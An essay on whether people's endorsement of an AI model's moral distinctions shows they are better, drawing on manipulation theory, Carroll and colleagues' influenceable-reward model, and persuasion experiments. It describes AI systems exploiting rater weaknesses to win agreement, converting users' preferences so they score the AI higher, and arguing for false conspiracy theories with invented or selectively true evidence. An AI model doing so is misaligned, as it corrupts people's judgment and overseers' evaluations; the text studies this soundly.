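Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions. People who are persuaded by argument or coerced by threat are aware of what is influencing them. Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint can explain why he did it, but a driver whose app lines up the next ride before he has thought about going home may not be able to explain why he is still working at midnight.

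By this account, the model manipulates Ines if it hides how it chose the harrowing story, but not if it tells her. That seems too lenient. A son who says "after all I've done for you" to get his mother to change her will is hiding nothing, yet most people would call this manipulative. The account can also be too strict unless it requires the hidden influence to exploit some weakness, because good teachers often order their examples to make a point clear and don't tell the class why they chose that order.

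In his survey of the philosophical debate, Robert Noggle describes three rival accounts of manipulation. The first is that it bypasses a person's reason, as a subliminal message would. The second is that it tricks her into believing, feeling or attending to the wrong things. The third is that it is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or a guilt trip.

The idea of bypassing reason does not easily explain what is wrong when an explainer tells Ines only the true facts that favor its distinction. She reasons well from what she has heard, and the fault lies in what the explainer left out. The trickery account can explain this fault, because the explainer has directed her attention away from something relevant. It also seems to cover the harrowing story, if the story makes her fear dependence more than she should. But she and the model disagree partly about how much she should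 fear it, so nobody can apply the trickery account to the story without first deciding which concept of kindness is better.

Noggle's own version avoids this by using the influencer's standards. A person manipulates someone when he tries to make them believe or feel something he considers mistaken. A con man fits this definition because he knows that the investment is worthless. To apply it to a language model, a tester would have to know what the model considers correct, and a model that sincerely held a bad concept would not count as manipulating people into accepting it.

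The pressure account covers the son and a model that repeats its point until Ines gives in, but it misses flattery, which people tend to enjoy. A more recent proposal defines manipulation as *careless* influence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether its methods reveal good reasons to the other person. This fits a model trained only to raise the rate of agreement, whether or not its influence is hidden. But an explainer who cares about giving good reasons could still mislead people by accident.

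A tester can avoid choosing among these accounts by forbidding any method that even one of them condemns, provided she can recognize the method without knowing whether the distinction is better. She can recognize hidden selection, the omission of contrary facts, and endless repetition without knowing this. A sad story told openly is harder to classify, because whether it distorts Ines's judgment depends on how much the sadness matters.

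### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

Writers on AI and human values have adopted a broader distinction between *legitimate* and *illegitimate* value change. These words describe only how the change came about. The new value may be good or bad in either case, just as a legitimately elected government may govern badly.

Suppose two men come to care deeply about looking after old people. One suspects he is missing something, takes weekend shifts at a care home, nearly quits twice, and eventually would not want to give the shifts up. The other joins a sect that reveres the elderly and uses isolation and drugs to change its recruits' minds. Both men end up with the same admirable value, but most people would want to stop the sect and leave the volunteer alone.

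One proposal is that the difference lies in the degree of *self-determination*, meaning how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Many cases fall in between. A man whose video feed gradually fills with touching scenes from care homes did not set out to change, but he could have turned the feed off. For Ines, self-determination would mean being able to interrupt the explanation, ask for the other side and leave with her old view intact.

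Self-determination can't be the whole difference. Someone may sensibly choose a month-long silent retreat knowing she can't leave halfway, and a remark overheard on a bus can change a person's mind for the better even though she didn't seek it out. The ability to stop is also little protection once the explanation has removed the wish to stop. Ines could have walked out at any point during the harrowing story.

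Preventing a legitimate change can also be wrong. People who adopt a fixed measure of something they value, such as grades for learning, tend to focus on what it captures and notice less of what it leaves out. A seven-point kindness scale gives a company numbers that are easy to compare, but raters who see only the scale may never discover the difference between attentive and inattentive help. A tester who shielded her raters from every influence would leave them stuck with the concept they started with.

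### Why a model cannot settle the matter by asking

Human explainers can do all of these things, but a capable AI may also be able to predict how a particular person will respond to each possible wording. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. Our current understanding of manipulation does not cover such cases well, so even an AI that wanted to avoid manipulating anyone would often be unsure what to do.

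An AI may not always be able to find out whether a way of influencing people is manipulative by asking them. Carlsmith points out that some situations may be too complex for humans to understand, and that others may leave no time for a question. Asking also influences people. If the AI foresees that different wordings will get different answers, it chooses the answer by choosing the wording, and it then faces the same kind of question about whether that choice is manipulative.

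Suppose, for example, that a model is deciding whether it may tell raters the harrowing story. It could ask 100 people whether an explainer may use a true story to show what dependence is like, and it predicts that 85 would say yes. It could also ask them whether an explainer may search forty true stories for the one that changes the most minds, and it predicts that only 20 would say yes. Both questions describe the plan accurately. A neutral wording would have to give the search its proper weight, and people disagree about what that weight is. Drawing a wording at random from a list would not help much, because somebody has to write the list.

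Asking people can still be useful in easier cases. If they gave the same answer to every accurate wording of the question, as they presumably would about brainwashing, the model couldn't use its foresight to control the result. Testers can also write the questions themselves as long as they understand what the model plans to do. Carlsmith's argument is strongest for systems whose plans people can no longer understand.

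Carlsmith concludes that such systems must be able and inclined to extend the concept of manipulation in ways that people would endorse on reflection. People can't wait for later AIs to work this out, because the AIs they rely on for the research could already be manipulating them. Carlsmith suggests, among other things, collecting excellent examples of people reasoning through live cases and training AIs on them. That would help, but whoever chose the examples would still need a way to tell good reflection from bad.

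### What happens when a system maximizes endorsement

Developers could instead train a model to produce whatever people will endorse. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, argues in *Legitimate Deliberation* that this would probably go wrong. Demski uses "endorsement" in a narrower sense, for trust in another judge. Alice endorses Bob's probability for a claim *X* if she expects to adopt it when she learns it:

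P(Alice)(*X* | Bob's probability for *X* is *p*) = *p*

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that requires people always to trust their future opinions in this way. Demski considers this unrealistic for humans, who forget things and may later be drunk, dreaming or exhausted. Similarly, Ines has no reason today to trust the opinion she will hold next week if flattery will produce it.

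People make mistakes about whom and what to trust. A system that searches for the output people will endorse most is therefore likely to find one that exploits such a mistake. A simple calculation shows why the search makes the problem worse. Suppose explanations win agreement partly through merit and partly by exploiting people's weaknesses. The two parts are independent, and each varies among explanations along a bell curve, with standard deviations *m* for merit and *w* for exploiting weaknesses. When an explanation wins more agreement than average, the expected share of the excess that comes from exploiting weaknesses is

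*w*² / (*m*² + *w*²).

If *w* is twice *m*, this share is four-fifths. Suppose the average explanation persuades 50 percent of raters, and a developer searches through thousands and finds one that persuades 90 percent. About 32 of the extra 40 points would then come from exploiting weaknesses and 8 from merit. An explanation picked at random would, on average, have no such excess.

Demski therefore distinguishes endorsement from *legitimacy*, the standard of good reasoning that people try to meet when they endorse something, but sometimes don't. An AI that regarded all future feedback as correct might manipulate people into approving of the manipulation. Demski wants an AI to trust feedback only as far as it is legitimate, so that it would disregard feedback obtained through manipulation. Developers could also treat endorsement as an imperfect proxy and have the system choose at random among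 highly endorsed outputs instead of always taking the top one. Together with the explanations above, this would reduce the exploitation but not eliminate it.

Demski lists many possible signs that reasoning is legitimate, including that nobody aimed it at a chosen conclusion, that it stands up to attempts to disprove it, and that no similarly legitimate argument supports the opposite conclusion. The model's case about the two neighbors may fail on the last point, since one can also argue that the neighbor who comes every month is kinder because she takes on a lasting tie. Demski doubts that any simple theory captures legitimacy, and warns that ruling out many forms of manipulation but missing a few could still be catastrophic. A commenter adds that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to different conclusions.

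### Scoring a system by people's later preferences

The same problem appears in a mathematical model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Researchers usually represent what a person wants by a fixed *reward function*, a rule that gives each action a score, and train an AI to earn the highest total. Carroll and colleagues instead give each of the person's possible mental states its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move her from one state to another.

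For example, suppose a model holds ten sessions with Ines, and in each one it can either press a bad distinction on her or leave her alone. She always scores a session of being left alone at 0. While she holds her original view, she scores a session of being pressed at −2. Pressing converts her by the next session, and while converted, she scores being pressed at +1. If the model leaves her alone for a session, she returns to her original view.

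| What the model does in all ten sessions | Total by her original view | Total by her view at each session | Total by her converted view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the distinction | −20 | +7 | +10 |
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, Ines dislikes the first session and likes the other nine, which gives −2 + 9 = 7. A model trained to maximize either of the two right-hand totals would convert her at once and keep her converted, even though every session is bad when judged by her original view. A company would be scoring the model in much the same way if it asked raters what they thought of the explanation only afterwards.

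In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. He scores this at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards, so over more than two steps the AI gets its highest total score by changing him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Shortening the period over which the AI adds up its score can help. In the example with Ines, pressing the distinction doesn't raise the AI's total over three sessions. But Carroll and colleagues found that short periods can create other incentives to influence people.

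Scoring everything by Ines's original view would protect her from this conversion, but it would also prevent her from refining her concept. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user, Charlie, wants at the start and train it to satisfy those wants. If Charlie initially approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of result *reward lock-in*.

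We can't tell from the numbers which view ought to count. Suppose the distinction is a good one, and Ines dislikes the first session because it makes her see that she has been unkind to her father. She is later glad she learned this. Every entry in the table stays the same, but many people would now want the model to continue. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose numbers also fit stories in which the influence seems desirable. Someone has to judge the influence itself, using information that isn't in the scores.

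Researchers compared eight ways of choosing or combining a person's changing preferences. Each either tended to make the AI influence people in undesirable ways or was so cautious that the AI couldn't act at all in many settings. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Anthropic's instructions to its models

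Companies have to guide their models before anyone has settled when a change of mind has been caused in the wrong way. In the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, published in January 2026, Askell and colleagues hope that where Claude sees further than people do, it can help them see better too. They want AIs to help people reflect in ways those people would endorse and see more wisely "by their own lights".

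Manipulation here means trying to influence someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. This standard rules out flattering Ines about her perceptiveness. It is less useful for judging the harrowing story, because people who disagree about whether dependence makes help less kind will also disagree about whether the story is relevant.

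Under the constitution, Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks with so many people that nudging them could have an outsized effect on society. An endorsement test in which Claude argued for its own distinction would therefore need a clear purpose and a fair presentation of the other side.

Askell and colleagues add a practical warning sign for manipulation. Claude should be suspicious of its own influence if it would not be comfortable disclosing it, or if it expects the person to be upset to learn of it. The first condition would catch many of the hidden influences that concern Susser and colleagues. The second resembles Williams's test, except that Claude has to predict the person's reaction.

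That prediction can go wrong in the same way as Ines's own review. The model might correctly predict that she won't mind how it chose the harrowing story, because the story will have changed her view of such methods by the time she finds out. The warning sign works better if the model considers how she would react *now*, before it has influenced her. If she would object, it can tell her how it chose the story and let her decide whether to hear it. She may refuse and miss something she would later have been glad to learn, but the model can still give her the argument without the story.

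## Measuring how much agreement proves

Even if a tester keeps flattery and hidden selection out of the explanation, she may still not know how strongly the 70 raters' acceptance of the model's distinction supports it. She also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how probable that much acceptance is if the distinction is better, divided by how probable it is if the distinction is not. To estimate this ratio, she has to run the same test on other distinctions whose merit she already knows.

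### From two rates to a degree of belief

Suppose the company decides in advance that a distinction counts as endorsed if at least 60 of 100 raters accept it. Write *R* for the claim that a distinction is a refinement and *E* for the result that raters endorse it. There are two ways to work out the probability that both are true, depending on which one starts with:

P(*R*) × P(*E* | *R*) = P(*E*) × P(*R* | *E*)

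Here P(*E* | *R*) is the probability that raters endorse a distinction if it is a refinement, and P(*R* | *E*) is the probability that it is a refinement if they endorse it. The same holds for distinctions that are not refinements:

P(not *R*) × P(*E* | not *R*) = P(*E*) × P(not *R* | *E*)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes P(*E*) and leaves the rule the tester needs:

P(*R* | *E*) / P(not *R* | *E*) = [P(*R*) / P(not *R*)] × [P(*E* | *R*) / P(*E* | not *R*)]

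In words, the odds after the test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a tester starts with a probability of 0.3 that the distinction about dependence is a refinement, which is odds of 3 to 7. She also tests 20 known refinements and 20 *decoy distinctions*, which she chose in advance because they are worse. The model explains both sets with equal skill. If raters endorse 14 of the refinements and 12 of the decoys, the likelihood ratio for an endorsement is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. Their endorsement of the distinction about dependence would then change the odds to 1 to 2, raising her probability only from 0.3 to about 0.33. If they endorse 14 refinements but only 2 decoys, the ratio is 7, and the same endorsement would change the odds to 3 to 1, raising her probability to 0.75.

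Among 100 distinctions like this one, 30 are refinements, and raters endorse 21 of them. In the bad case, raters also endorse 42 of the other 70, so 21 of the 63 endorsed distinctions, or a third, are refinements. In the good case, they endorse only 7 of the other 70, so refinements make up 21 of the 28 endorsed distinctions, or three quarters.

Rejection is also evidence. If raters endorse 70 percent of refinements and 10 percent of decoys, they reject 30 percent of refinements and 90 percent of decoys. The likelihood ratio for a rejected distinction is therefore 1/3, which lowers belief in it from 0.3 to about 0.13. If raters endorsed 60 percent of decoys instead, a rejection would lower belief only to 0.24.

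The starting probability also matters. A model that scores thousands of cases may draw hundreds of distinctions that people do not, and most of them may be accidents of training. If only one in twenty is a refinement, even a likelihood ratio of 7 gives an endorsed distinction only a 0.27 probability of being one.

Twenty distinctions of each kind is also a small sample. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval around the ratio of 7 runs from about 1.8 to 27, so the tester's belief could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.92. If raters endorsed none of the decoys, the ratio would seem to be infinite, but with only 20 decoys the true endorsement rate could still be as high as 14 percent, so the tester could safely claim a ratio of about 5.

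She would have to check very high agreement against the decoys before treating it as especially strong evidence. Suppose 3 refinements and 6 decoys each win over more than 90 raters, because the model happened to find a very persuasive story for those six decoys. A distinction that wins over 95 raters would then have a ratio of 1/2, which should lower her belief from 0.3 to 0.18.

### Choosing decoys

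For the two neighbors, one suitable decoy is a distinction that rates help as less kind when the recipient is unlikely to repay it. In one story, the neighbor pays the bills of a widower who will live next door for years and is good at mending bicycles. In another, the widower is about to move abroad to live with his daughter, so the decoy gives the neighbor a lower score. People admire help as kind largely because the helper isn't after a return, so the decoy gives lower scores to the cases they admire most. The model could still argue that neighbors look after each other, and that help a man can never return makes him feel like a burden.

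Talk of burdens also suits the argument for the model's own distinction. If raters accept both arguments, they may be responding to the talk of burdens rather than to anything about dependence.

Decoys that are too easy make a test look better than it is. Hardly anyone would agree that closing an elevator door on a mosquito is as bad as closing it on a neighbor, however well the model argued, so a set of such decoys would give a huge ratio but little evidence about subtler errors. The test looks worse than it is if some decoys are actually refinements that the tester has mistaken for errors. If 4 of the 20 decoys are refinements, and raters endorse 70 percent of refinements and 10 percent of the rest, they will endorse about 22 percent of the decoys, and the tester will calculate a ratio of 3.2 instead of the true 7.

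The decoys should also resemble mistakes the model would make. "Not a refinement" includes distinctions that are neither better nor worse, as well as errors for which the model has a compelling argument. A tester who invents all the decoys herself may think only of errors that people recognize as errors. She could add distinctions that earlier models drew and their developers later corrected.

Explaining the decoys with equal skill requires equal effort at every stage. If the company tried forty drafts of the explanation for the real distinction and kept the most convincing one, it has to do the same for each decoy. Raters must not know which distinctions are decoys, and ideally whoever edits the explanations shouldn't know either.

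### Finding refinements that people already know to be good

The known refinements are harder to find because they have to be better beyond reasonable doubt but also new to the raters. Most adults already distinguish an accident from carelessness, so their accepting that distinction would show nothing about the explanation.

Some candidate distinctions could come from occupations where people meet certain situations far more often than others do. A hospice nurse, for example, may distinguish comforting a dying man from cheering him up so briskly that he can't say what he wanted to say. Someone who has never sat with a dying person may score both as equally kind, then see the difference at once. Other candidates are distinctions that people once lacked and that hardly anyone has given up after learning them, such as the distinction between agreeing to something and not resisting it. To test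 these, the tester would need raters who haven't learned them yet.

Both sources over-represent refinements that people find easy to accept, because harder ones never became well known. A model's genuine refinement may be stranger. If raters would endorse only 40 percent of such refinements instead of 70 percent, the ratio with 2 endorsed decoys falls from 7 to 4, and belief rises to only 0.63 instead of 0.75.

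Factual questions avoid the difficulty because their answers are not in doubt. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. When the model disagreed with a student's confident answer on the first question they discussed, it persuaded the student 84 percent of the time if it was right and 57 percent if it was wrong. Persuasion was therefore about 1.5 times as likely when the model was right, which is enough to raise a belief from 0.3 to 0.39.

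On questions where the students had been least sure, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. In one experiment it persuaded 76 percent when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters hearing a new distinction about kindness are probably more like these unsure students than the confident ones, so their agreement may be very weak evidence that the distinction is better.

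The students could learn from experience only if someone told them the right answers. When they got this feedback after every question, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61 percent of them on the fifth question, compared with 95 percent for a model that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 89 and 90 percent, respectively. Nobody can tell Ines the right answers about kindness, so she is like the students without feedback.

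Jones and colleagues also separated the effect of explanation from that of bare assertion. For each student, they picked the correct answer the student was surest of and had the model argue against it. The conversation changed the student's answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a one-line message naming the wrong answer. An endorsement test depends on explanation, which can more than double the rate at which people accept something false.

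### Why a thousand listeners are not a thousand witnesses

A company with a disappointing ratio might hope to make up for it with more raters. Suppose each rater accepts a refinement with probability 0.7 and a worse distinction with probability 0.6. If 700 of 1,000 raters accept the model's distinction, and their answers are independent apart from its merit, the tester can multiply all their individual ratios:

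(0.7/0.6)⁷⁰⁰ × (0.3/0.4)³⁰⁰ ≈ 2.4 billion

She would be practically certain, but the raters all heard the same explanation. An unusually moving anecdote in it could raise everyone's chance of accepting a worse distinction from 60 to 70 percent. With a thousand raters, she would then know precisely that the explanation persuades 70 percent of people, but not whether the anecdote or the merit of the distinction persuaded them.

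The loss is easy to calculate. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two raters' answers that arises because they heard the same explanation. The average of *n* raters is then no more precise than the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about 9 independent ones, a thousand are worth about 9.9, and no number of raters is worth more than 10.

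Adding explanations helps much more than adding raters. If twenty people each write an explanation and fifty raters hear each one, those thousand raters provide about as much evidence as 170 independent ones, provided that the explanations share no weaknesses. Twenty explanations by one model probably share some, since the model may use the same sort of anecdote every time. Raters with the same upbringing may also share a blind spot that varying the explanations would not reveal.

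This is why the rule above is based on the number of distinctions, not the number of raters. Testing one distinction on 100 people counts as one trial, while testing 20 decoys counts as 20.

### How true statements can mislead a rational listener

The decoy rate can be high even if the explainer has to tell the truth and the raters are sensible, as an example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows. A prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as probable as innocence. With no evidence she would acquit everyone, and with complete evidence she would convict 30 percent.

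The prosecutor can get twice as many convictions by choosing what to investigate. Out of 100 defendants, he picks an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees that result, she correctly concludes that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and she convicts. So she convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

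She makes no error of reasoning. Her average belief in guilt is still 0.3, because her belief is 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in 40. But the investigation has not made her more accurate. She now decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, the same number she would have got by acquitting everyone without investigating.

The example assumes that the judge and the prosecutor start with the same belief, that she knows how he designed the investigation, and that he must report its full result. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. She minds convicting an innocent person as much as acquitting a guilty one, and she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally probable. If she instead required a probability of guilt of *t*, the prosecutor could obtain convictions in at most 0.3/*t* of cases, which is one third when *t* is 0.9.

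An explainer could do something similar with distinctions. Suppose it examines only how the people who received help are doing a year later. Of 100 distinctions, 30 are refinements, and all 30 look good in this comparison, as do 30 of the other 70. Raters who know this and accept any distinction with even odds of being a refinement will accept 60, half of them worse. The tester's rule still gives the right answer, because refinements are 2.33 times as likely as the others to look good (1 to 3/7), which raises the probability that a distinction is a refinement from 0.3 to 0.5.

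In a real test, the explainer may also be able to see results before choosing which to report, which Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out. Suppose it makes ten comparisons and reports one that favors its distinction. If each comparison independently has a 3 in 7 chance of favoring a worse distinction, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (4/7)¹⁰, or 99.6 percent. The explainer can then report a true and relevant finding for almost any distinction, so raters who believe that it made only one comparison will accept nearly all 100, and the likelihood ratio falls to almost 1.

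### Arguing for the false side

Experiments on conspiracy theories come close to a test with decoys, because the researchers had the same model argue for and against the same kind of claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth from 0 to 100. They kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the participants rated the theory again afterward. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged about 91 percent false and only 2 percent true.

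In the first of the four studies, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two shifts could have been due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against) and as containing more new information. A tester who asked raters whether the explanation was good would therefore have favored the wrong side.

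Large changes of mind did occur more often when the argument favored the truth. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 percent of the people who heard the case against a theory and in 7 percent of those who heard the case for one. A tester who counted only changes that large would get a ratio of 2.3, which would raise a belief of 0.3 to about 0.5. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact, but it appeared again with newer models in their last study. It suggests that a rater who lowers the bill-payer's score from 6 to 5 provides weaker evidence than one who lowers it to 2, though a tester would have to confirm this with decoys about kindness.

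The table shows the average changes in belief for the models that mostly followed instructions. Unless otherwise noted, the researchers had told the models they could invent evidence.

| Model | Change when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | How often it did argue for the theory when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% |
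| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% |

Instructing the model to be accurate created a larger gap in persuasiveness between the two sides than any other measure did. It cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to support. But even when it kept to its side, it was less persuasive than without the instruction.

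The model still raised belief in the theory, mostly with true statements. Among the conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 11 points in each of the first two studies and by 5 under the accuracy instruction. The model could mention a suspicious fact and leave out the context that explained it. This is the prosecutor's method in practice, and checking whether each sentence is true would not catch it.

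GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it usually refused to take the false side. It argued for the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average. Such refusals would distort a test that uses decoys. A model that won't argue properly for distinctions it considers wrong will persuade more people of its own distinction than of its decoys. The ratio will then look excellent even if the model's own distinction is wrong, as long as the model sincerely believes in it. The tester needs to check that the model tried to defend each decoy, or have another model or a person defend them.

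She can't use the rates from someone else's experiment either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. On conspiracy theories, Grok was about as persuasive as the others, so the topic seems to matter as well as the model. Developers have also released stronger models since these experiments.

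In the last study by Costello and colleagues, asking people what they would say in public separated true from false better than asking what they believed. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would publicly post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Gemini or Grok, even though private belief had moved a good deal. People may just be cautious about posting a claim that could embarrass them. Endorsing a worse distinction about kindness carries no such risk, so a similar question in an endorsement test might not separate refinements from decoys nearly as well.

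### Moral views pushed in opposite directions

An endorsement test concerns values rather than factual claims such as conspiracy theories. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. The rule-based chatbot argued that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the utilitarian chatbot argued that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Each of the 124 participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one randomly assigned chatbot.

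A harmful act would do more good than harm in half of the dilemmas, but not in the other half. Someone who rejects the act in both kinds of dilemma is respecting a rule against harm, and someone who rejects it only when it would not do more good than harm is weighing consequences. The researchers calculated a separate score for each tendency from the pattern of answers. At the start, the scores had a standard deviation of a little under 1.

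The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based score by 0.83, from −0.23 to 0.60, and the utilitarian chatbot raised their utilitarian score by 0.84, from −0.24 to 0.60. Where the two approaches recommend opposite acts, they cannot both be improvements on what people thought before. If exactly one of them is better, a tester could not tell which from this experiment, so the shift toward either approach is almost no evidence that it is better.

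A defender of the endorsement test could point out that, in all the experiments described here, people heard only the chatbot's side. These experiments show how much one-sided explanation can sway people, and a test with an opponent might have a much better ratio.

### Whether people would have changed their answers anyway

Some changes that look like persuasion would happen without any explanation. A rating is partly a matter of chance, such as how closely the rater read the story. People who give an unusually high score are more likely than others to have had chance push them upward, so their next score tends to be lower. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If the average score is 5.5 and two ratings by the same people correlate at 0.8, those who first answered 7.5 will on average answer

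5.5 + 0.8 × (7.5 − 5.5) = 7.1

the next time, even if nobody has spoken to them. Those who first answered 3.2 will on average rise to about 3.7.

This matters for a small experiment reported to have shifted moral judgments in both directions. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong read scenarios and rate how immoral the act in each was, from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. For half of the scenarios, participants then talked with a chatbot about the act for five minutes, and the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other half, they talked about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

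Among people whom the chatbot nudged toward leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98. The chatbot also nudged 26 of the people who completed the experiment toward strictness on some scenario, and their average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44. But the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction that regression to the mean would have moved them anyway. The main comparison group does not rule out regression as the explanation, because it mixed high and low first ratings, whose drifts would cancel out.

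Teng and colleagues therefore matched the persuasive and neutral conversations by whether the scenario's first rating was high or low. Over five minutes, ratings hardly moved in the neutral conversations but did move in the persuasive ones, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate change. The evidence for the shift toward leniency is rather thin, because the difference only just passed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.045). The neutral conversations were not about the acts, so some of the change might also come from thinking about an act for five minutes, whatever the chatbot said.

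Regression cannot explain the main results of the other two experiments. Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, and both groups started with nearly the same scores, so regression would have affected them alike. In the first conspiracy study, regression could not have produced the 25.7-point gap between people who heard opposite arguments. It could have made one side look slightly more persuasive than it was, because the study had no group that rated a theory twice without discussing it. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier experiments in which such groups hardly changed.

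A company could easily make this mistake. It might invite only the raters who had given the bill-paying neighbor a 6 or a 7, since they disagree with the model. Some of them would give her a lower score the next time even without hearing an explanation, and the company would count them as persuaded. To correct for this, the tester can randomly choose some of the invited raters to score the stories twice without an explanation, and subtract their change from everyone else's.

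### Agreement that lasts

A tester can't assume that anyone who still agrees after two weeks has agreed for a good reason. Lyu and colleagues brought their participants back after two weeks to judge the same 20 dilemmas alone. The two chatbots had argued for conflicting principles, yet both groups kept most of their shift. The rule-based group kept 0.60 of its 0.83-point shift, or 72 percent, and the utilitarian group kept 0.68 of 0.84, or 81 percent.

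Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had internalized the arguments. But participants saw the same dilemmas again, so they may also have remembered some of their earlier answers. A follow-up with new dilemmas would have been a better test of whether they were still using the principle.

The researchers also tested for effects on other questions in a second experiment with 274 Americans, though without a delay. People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rule-based thinking than those who had judged the dilemmas alone (0.45 against −0.18), and this difference was associated with less support for new policies on matters from abortion to compulsory vaccination. The utilitarian chatbot also raised people's utilitarian score, from 0.01 to 0.62, but their views on the policies did not change consistently. So people may apply a principle to cases that the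 explainer never mentioned, but this analysis rests partly on correlations between people's scores and their policy views, which other influences could affect despite random assignment.

The evidence that the Hong Kong shifts lasted is weaker than the study's title suggests. After two weeks, the average rating in the lenient group was 6.81, slightly lower than just after the conversation. But the high ratings in the neutral group had also fallen, as regression to the mean would predict. The researchers compared the matched groups' changes from just after the conversation to the follow-up, but reported no such comparison from the first rating to the follow-up. So it is unclear how much of the drop at two weeks the chatbot caused.

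The researchers corrected the false beliefs about conspiracies at once, so no one knows whether those beliefs would have lasted. In the first study, a fresh copy of GPT-4o told participants which claims had been false and rebutted each one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A tester can likewise have someone rebut the explanation for every distinction and see whether agreement with the refinements holds up better than agreement with the decoys. But the correction worked by exposing false statements, and an explanation that misleads with true statements contains fewer false ones to expose.

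The same rule applies to lasting agreement, as long as the tester measures it for decoys too. Suppose raters at first endorse 14 of 20 refinements and 12 of 20 decoys, the weak case with a ratio of 1.17. Two weeks later, they still endorse 12 of the refinements but only 3 of the decoys. For a distinction that raters endorse both times, the ratio is 12 to 3, or 4, and a belief of 0.3 rises to 0.63. If they still endorse all 14 refinements and all 12 decoys, the ratio stays at 1.17 and the wait has added no evidence. Agreement may also last among raters who never weighed the reasons, for instance because they remember that the AI was confident and have not thought about kindness since.

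## Agreement that comes from deference, flattery or rationalization

A tester can use decoys to measure how often raters accept a worse distinction, but not to find out why. She needs to know why before she can improve the test. If the raters take the model's word, she can hide which answer the model prefers. If they agree because the explanation flatters them, she has to rewrite the explanation.

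Asking raters whether an AI influenced them is a poor way to find out. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and two colleagues showed people a statement by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then asked for their own judgment. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80 percent said the statement had not influenced them, although their answers tended to match it. The researchers also asked people what they would have answered without the advice, and even those answers differed depending on which advice they had read, according to an account on the University of Southern Denmark's website. So a rater who believes she would have agreed anyway may be wrong. A tester can learn more by changing what raters hear and seeing how their answers change.

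### Taking the model's word for it

Deference is often sensible. Most people who believe that there are more than four states of matter have never checked, and rely on physicists. But in an endorsement test, raters who defer to the model only repeat its answer. If all 70 raters who accept the line about dependence do so because the model recommended it, the company learns only that the model recommended it. A rater can also defer partially, giving some weight to an argument and some to the fact that an AI made it.

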